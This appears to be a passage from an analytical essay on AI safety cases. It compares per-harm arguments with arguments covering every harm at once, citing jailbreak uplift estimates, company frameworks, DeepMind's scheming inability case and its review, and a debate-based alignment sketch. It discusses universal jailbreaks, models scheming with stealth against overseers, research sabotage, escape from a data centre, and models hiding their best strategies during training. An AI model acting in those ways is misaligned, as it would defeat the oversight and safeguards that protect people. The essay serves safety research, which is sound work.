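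Reusing inputs from harm A would hide this. If the developer assumed that evasion takes 60 days for harm B too, the expert would need 61 days with the assistant and 60 without it, so the uplift would appear to be about zero. If the developer kept the rule that an attempt lasts more than two weeks, an expert who finished in three days would not count.

The safeguards could be made strong enough for harm B, but only if jailbreaks were very hard to find. If half the experts would persist for 30 days and a single jailbreak took 29 days to find, the expected damage would fall to $150 million and the uplift to $90 million, just within the limit. The UK AI Security Institute's team needed only hours to find the biological jailbreaks described earlier.

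The month of reaction time would also be too long for harm B. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the experts would again need only a day, and harm B's uplift would jump from $90 million to $240 million a year almost at once. A novice who started on harm A that day would still need a month, although those already well into the work would finish sooner.

### Which inputs can stay the same

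The same access rules can serve for both harms, as can the measured time it takes to replace a banned account. Clymer and colleagues note that the developer needs to measure this time only once for a given set of identity checks. But the developer must estimate the number of bans again for the second harm. In the example, the developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, so a novice who makes 90 requests may lose several accounts, while an expert who makes five may lose none.

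Experts may also get better access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers. A university biologist is more likely to qualify than a novice, so the developer would need to consider whether an attacker could obtain or borrow an exempt account.

The red team can use one budget for both harms if it is large enough for both kinds of attacker. The example's $30,000 would be far too low for the expert teams described in Anthropic's policy. Those teams may have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates. Even with the larger budget, the red team would have to search separately for each harm.

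Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) raises a related concern, that the company might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing testing methods, including its public bug bounty, could simulate. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that matched the combined findings of all the bounty's participants, and says it did so on 6 October 2026. The comparison covered classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic would need further evidence before relying on the same method for hacking.

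### When one jailbreak opens both harms

Even if the developer has estimated the harms separately, the harms may not be independent, because a universal jailbreak could bypass the safeguards on every subject at once.

Suppose two harms each attract a separate group of attackers, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of finding a working jailbreak in a given year. Each harm causes $100 million of damage once a jailbreak makes it possible. The table compares three possibilities.

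| How the jailbreaks work | Chance of at least one harm | Chance of both | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each opens only one harm, independently | 19% | 1% | $20 million |
| Both groups find the same one or neither does, and it opens both harms | 10% | 10% | $20 million |
| Each group searches independently, but any discovery opens both harms | 19% | 19% | $38 million |

In the second row, the two harms always happen together, but the expected damage is the same as in the first row. Dependence alone makes a year with any harm less likely and a year with both much more likely. It raises the expected damage only if two disasters at once do more damage than two separate ones. If the pair cost $250 million, for example, because it overwhelmed the emergency services, the expected damage would be $20.5 million in the first row and $25 million in the second.

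The third row is more worrying for a developer who writes separate safety cases. In each one, the developer counted only the attackers interested in that harm and put their chance of success at 10 per cent. But either group's success now makes both harms possible, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is 19 per cent. The expected damage nearly doubles, and reading either case alone would not reveal the error.

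Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful plans may discover a jailbreak and share it, so attackers need not find one themselves. Their red team can search the internet and buy jailbreaks while the model is in use, which should catch some methods first found for other purposes. A developer with several safety cases could also give each red team every jailbreak the others have found.

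Real safeguards probably fall between the rows, because some cover only one subject, such as biological weapons. Shared safeguards can also help the defender, because a patch for a jailbreak found through harm A may also protect against harm B.

### How developers divide the risks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate safety case for each risk domain and works out the one for hacking. It is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. The paper first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Since nobody can list novel attacks in advance, the developer monitors for them after release.

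Conventional attacks break down further into "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. To test this, the developer gives the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The claim fails if the model could raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. Goemans and colleagues also vary how hard evaluators must work to bring out the model's abilities. Limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but testing for a state's hackers requires the best available tools and further training of the model.

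To limit the work, they let developers concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI can't help with these, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut within a category such as malware, where the developer tests a harm for which jailbreaking should be especially easy. Both are attempts to find a bounding load, and both depend on the tasks that people rank as harder also being harder for the model. A model that was poor at writing convincing phishing emails but excellent at analysing code would break that order, so the developer needs evidence that the order holds.

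Goemans and colleagues say that, besides the separate cases, somebody must show that the list of domains is complete and that the acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. They expect developers to rely on outside assessments for this, including some from governments. In the invented example, harm A passes with an uplift of $72 million, and harm B, after its safeguards improve, passes with $90 million. Together they add $162 million, so the assistant should not be released if the limit for the whole assistant is $100 million.

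That sum requires numbers, and Goemans and colleagues prefer qualitative thresholds because they don't think anyone can yet evaluate quantitative ones reliably. Clymer and colleagues convert qualitative risk levels into numbers, though they describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Even with rough numbers, a developer can see when several tolerable risks add up to an intolerable one, provided that the risks are measured in the same unit, since a limit in deaths can't be added to one in dollars.

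Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes in three domains (cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control) and lists threat scenarios under each. The attackers differ between outcomes. They have low or moderate skill in the scenarios for known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons and high skill in those for high-impact weapons. A model counts as "high" risk if its deployment could substantially contribute to any one scenario, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another.

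Meta is less specific about differences between harms when it tests safeguards. It says attacks should be realistic for both the deployment and the threat scenario, but its examples vary only with the deployment: attackers can send prompts to a closed model, and can also retrain one whose weights are public. As an illustration for biology, Meta requires refusals or safe answers to at least 80 per cent of requests on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 per cent under a typical set of attacks. It may require more where the risk is greater. A model that only just met the 40 per cent threshold would give unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the attacked requests. If every attempt had a 60 per cent chance of success, an expert who needed five unsafe answers would get them in about eight attempts on average.

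Anthropic's policy sets separate thresholds for existing and novel weapons. The first concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, and the second concerns well-resourced teams. For novel weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for existing weapons to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. The same kind of safeguards may therefore work for both thresholds, but for novel weapons they have to withstand stronger attackers.

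These divisions have changed over time. According to its version history, Anthropic (2026) added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes in March 2025 and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a separate argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One of the argument's eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient.

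OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Each has its own High and Critical thresholds and different responses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an online forum, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in that one category for Astra, then an unreleased model.

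Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. By November, OpenAI was describing its protections by layer and by stage of development. It described relying more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment after release. A developer can therefore set separate thresholds for different harms and still use safeguards that protect against all of them.

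### The case against separate arguments

The most obvious objection is that each new harm needs its own experts, requests, capability tests and red-team time, and few people know enough about pathogens or power grids to supply the estimates. A developer with ten harms to cover might produce ten weak safety cases instead of two good ones. Cautious guesses can replace some of the research, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

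A developer can save money by monitoring conversations for several harms with one system instead of a separate system for each, even if it has to measure that system's performance on each harm. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing.

Separate categories can also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put nuclear and radiological risks among its "Research Categories", for which the company was still developing threat models and tests, and removed persuasion from the framework. Other company policies cover persuasion, but an attack may cross these boundaries. Someone might use a model to deceive a laboratory employee, break into the laboratory's computers, and then grow a stolen pathogen. Each step could stay below the threshold in its own category while the whole plan was dangerous. Meta acknowledges that it can't anticipate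 every scenario, and Goemans and colleagues leave open how a developer would know that its list of risk models is complete. Partly for this reason, some researchers look for arguments that cover every harm at once.

Finally, separate safety cases can count the same people twice. Suppose 20 people a year have the skills for either of two harms and will attempt whichever looks easier. If the assistant adds $4 million of expected damage per attempt for either harm, the uplift in a safety case that counts all 20 people is $80 million. Two such cases add up to $160 million, but the true total is $80 million because each person makes only one attempt. If the limit for the whole assistant were $100 million, the developer would withhold it unnecessarily.

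Assigning ten of the 20 people to each safety case gives the right total until the developer strengthens the safeguards against one harm. All 20 may then turn to the other harm, but its safety case allowed for only ten. It is safer to count all 20 in each case, and to count them only once in the total.

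## Arguments that cover every harm with one assumption

Two safety cases for AI models that might cause harm on their own initiative try to cover many harms without a separate argument for each. Google DeepMind argues that its model lacks abilities that any severe harm would require. A sketch from the UK AI Security Institute sets an upper limit on how often a model makes errors and assumes that every error does as much damage as possible.

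### Two abilities that every harm is supposed to need

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise the argument:

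1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm.

A model with situational awareness knows facts about language models and its own deployment, can use those facts for its purposes, and looks for more of them. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing.

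Let C_k mean that the model can cause harm k, A that it has enough situational awareness, and S that it has enough stealth. The premise is

C_k ⇒ (A and S), for every harm k in scope.

If either A or S is false, C_k is false for every harm. Evaluators need to test only two abilities, however many harms there are, and the conclusion extends to harms nobody has thought of, as long as those harms require both abilities.

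Sharing an argument also changes how likely a safety case is to contain a mistake. Suppose a developer writes a separate argument for each of ten harms, and each argument has an independent 5 per cent chance of being mistaken. The chance that at least one is mistaken is about 40 per cent. A single shared argument might have just a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken, but a mistake in it would affect all ten harms.

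DeepMind set the threshold for stealth at the level of the best humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to do the same. The threshold therefore depends on how good the overseers are, even though DeepMind presents this as an argument about what the model cannot do.

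### Harms that need neither ability

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. They first read DeepMind's paper separately, to avoid influencing each other, and wrote down their doubts. They then modelled the system, traced ways it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They aimed to show that the system was not safe, which offsets the bias of people who assess their own product.

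DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They examined four types of routes to severe harm.

| Route to severe harm | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits this | Probably needed | Generally not needed |
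| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | Not needed | Not needed |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Needed, but less than DeepMind assumes | Needed, but less than DeepMind assumes |
| An employee's mistake lets a model cause harm | Helpful | Helpful |

The requirements are lower for direct harm because the software around a model can supply part of what the model lacks. For example, a model does not need to work out where it is running if its instructions contain that information.

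Barrett and colleagues recommend showing that both abilities are absent. This would extend the argument to any harm that needs at least one of them, such as weakening safety systems, but not to harms that need neither.

DeepMind could answer that over-reliance and employees' mistakes are not scheming. Most of its paper is about severe harm "via scheming", and a model can hardly pursue a goal covertly without some awareness and some concealment. But the paper's main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", and the reviewers took the broad wording to be intentional. If the claim were limited to scheming, the premise would be almost true by definition and so much easier to defend, but the safety case would cover fewer harms.

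The reviewers also challenged the comparison with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents were accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would have escaped detection, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. However, nobody hid anything in the CrowdStrike case, so severe harm does not always require exceptional stealth.

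### The same few tests for every harm

DeepMind gave Gemini eleven tests of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests among them, because nine check whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the tested behaviours, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use, when it might also have tools and memory.

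Because one argument covers every harm, a narrow test weakens the case for all of them, including harms that have nothing to do with configuration files. If each harm had its own argument, the test would weaken only one of those arguments.

The argument also stops holding for every harm at the same time. DeepMind meant it to cover immediate successors within four months, and developers keep improving models' awareness and planning because these abilities make models more useful. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, and misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios. Those tests measured the models' tendencies rather than their abilities, so they do not refute the 2025 conclusion, but they are a reason to repeat the ability tests before applying it to a newer model.

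DeepMind clarified its headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review does not include a response. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. METR, which evaluates AI models, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed one of the company's risk reports in 2025. METR obtained non-public evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

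Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still groups the two abilities together in one capability level, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the level's definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. In the previous version, Google DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk to accept.

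### Treating every error as the worst one

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for a model that can cause serious harm. Its hypothetical AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for research. One copy answers staff's questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

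People may be unable to check such work directly, so the company trains the model through debate. One AI supports its answer with smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Human judges, or software that imitates them, only need to rule on the smallest claims. If the rules are right, neither debater can gain by being dishonest.

The safety case then rests on four claims:

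1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim contains the assumption that covers every harm. Because nobody can tell where the human judging fails or what the remaining errors would do, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error has the worst outcome possible in that setting, as if a perfectly competent adversary had chosen it.

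In the notation for bounding loads, let g_k(e) be the severity of error e for harm k, with every harm measured in the same unit. The assumed loss per error, ρ, has to satisfy

ρ ≥ g_k(e), for every possible error e and every harm k in scope.

A ρ that meets this condition is a bounding load for all the harms together. The developer does not need to know whether a particular mistake would ruin an experiment or help the model escape, because the calculation already counts every mistake as the most harmful kind. The main version of the sketch is simpler and classifies outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable.

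Buhl and colleagues also suggest a version that adds up losses. Suppose the model makes T decisions, developers update it every q decisions, and ε′ is the error rate after training. The total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most of the order of

ρ · q · √T + ρ · ε′ · T.

The first term comes from the delay before retraining, and the second comes from the errors that remain after training. Both are proportional to ρ, so the method works only when a single decision can do only limited damage. If one error could do unlimited damage, no error rate above zero would be low enough.

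### Why the sketch still separates three threats

To show that the model is safe, the developer needs to know both its error rate and how many errors it takes to cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues call the second number Z, and it can differ from one harm to another.

They therefore divide the fourth claim into three threats. The model could sabotage research by producing false papers, send out malicious code, or escape from the data centre. These are meant to cover every possible harm, because the model can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre or by leaving it.

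For simplicity, Buhl and colleagues work out the argument only for research sabotage. Their safeguard is a separately trained checker that debates each paper several times and rejects any found false in even one debate. A misleading paper would have to survive every debate, so they hope to show that sabotage takes many bad actions. That reasoning doesn't cover escape, which depends on the security of the data centre. The copy that answers questions needs a further argument because it could persuade staff or give them misleading advice. Another argument has to show that the two copies are no more dangerous together than separately.

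The developer could conservatively apply the smallest Z to every threat, but finding it means analysing all the threats.

### What the worst-outcome assumption costs

Suppose the model produces a million outputs, one error is enough for an unacceptable outcome, and the developer accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that this happens. If errors are independent, the error rate has to satisfy

(1 − ε)^1,000,000 ≥ 0.999,

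which gives an ε of about one in a billion. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about three billion correct outputs in a row and a reliable way to recognise a correct output. Barrett and colleagues note that industries with severe hazards typically demand failure probabilities of about one in a billion, and that no known method can establish them by testing a system only from the outside. Buhl and colleagues instead hope to derive the bound from mathematical results about the training game.

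The requirement becomes much easier to meet if a harm takes several errors. The table keeps the million outputs and the 1-in-1,000 chance.

| Errors needed for the harm | Highest error rate if errors are independent | Highest average error rate if errors can come together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 10 | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 100 million |
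| 100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The last column allows for a model that makes all its errors in one deployment out of 1,000. If the harm takes 100 errors, such a model averages one error in 10 million outputs and still causes the harm once in 1,000 deployments. A developer who assumes a competent adversary should probably use this column. Continued training might interrupt a run of errors, but only after a delay.

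Most real errors would be harmless, such as a badly labelled chart. If the developer could show that at most one error in 1,000 could cause serious damage, the acceptable error rate in the first row would rise to about one in a million. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges miss severe errors less often than trivial ones. To use that idea, the developer would need evidence about which errors are severe for which harm, and so would have to study the harms separately again.

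Like the stacked caution in reactor analysis, the developer's approach also reduces usefulness. The model works offline, its environment does not persist between runs, and it avoids questions that involve value judgements. The debate method returns no answer to some difficult questions.

### Errors that add up

The calculation for research sabotage covers one run in the data centre at a time. Suppose a harm requires ten errors and the model averages 0.1 errors per run. Ten independent errors in one run are practically impossible, but 100 runs produce ten on average. If errors from different runs could contribute to the same plan, the harm would be slightly more likely than not over 100 runs.

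The company resets the data centre to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the reset could fail, or that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. A long series of papers could also mislead without containing a false statement. The bound does not cover this case because such papers may never register as errors in the debate.

The sketch also needs evidence that the model did not hold back its best strategies during training, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be used where a few errors could be disastrous, and the third and fourth claims both fail in those settings.

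DeepMind's premise makes a model look safer than it is if even one severe harm requires neither awareness nor stealth. If the sketch exaggerates the worst damage that errors can do, the model instead looks too dangerous, and the developer may restrict or withhold a useful system. The sketch overestimates the danger in this way only if the error rate is correct and the errors cannot combine in ways that the calculation leaves out.

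If a new harm were discovered, DeepMind would have to check whether it requires the two abilities, while a developer using the debate sketch would have to check how few errors could cause it.

### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, say that safety cases for frontier AI generally differ from what older industries mean by the term. Their examples include the debate sketch but not DeepMind's safety case. They complain that frontier AI developers tend to finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because the tests revealed no danger. Aircraft makers base their safety argument on decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests.

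The complaint nevertheless fits DeepMind's argument better than it fits the debate sketch, which relies mainly on how the company trains the model. Barrett and colleagues similarly object that DeepMind relies only on tests of the model. They want evidence that the developer controls later changes, protects its testing software from interference and gives someone the authority to stop a deployment. Feakins and colleagues also found claims in the cyber inability template that cite evidence without explaining why it supports them, and Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in DeepMind's safety case.

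Feakins and colleagues propose starting the safety case when development starts and maintaining it until the system is retired. The developer would identify hazards, try to eliminate them, and reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain. A hazard log would track each hazard, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The worked example starts from one claim, that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and divides it into two hazardous events. One is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Each event has its own controls during development, deployment and later use.

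They also sketch how a developer might reduce the weapons risk. Because the developer cannot remove all the dangerous information from the training data, it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds further safety training. But training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept this. This is the same kind of trade-off as adding ballast to the tank, and DeepMind's argument would not reveal it because flattery requires neither stealth nor situational awareness.

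Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, which Feakins and colleagues find difficult to do for extreme harms. If human extinction were treated as infinitely severe, any chance of it would make the risk infinite, just as an unlimited ρ defeats the debate sketch. They turn to a British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer using this rule alone would know when to stop adding safeguards, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

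Their method also depends on a list of hazards, and they admit it is currently unclear which hazardous events the list should include for a frontier AI system.
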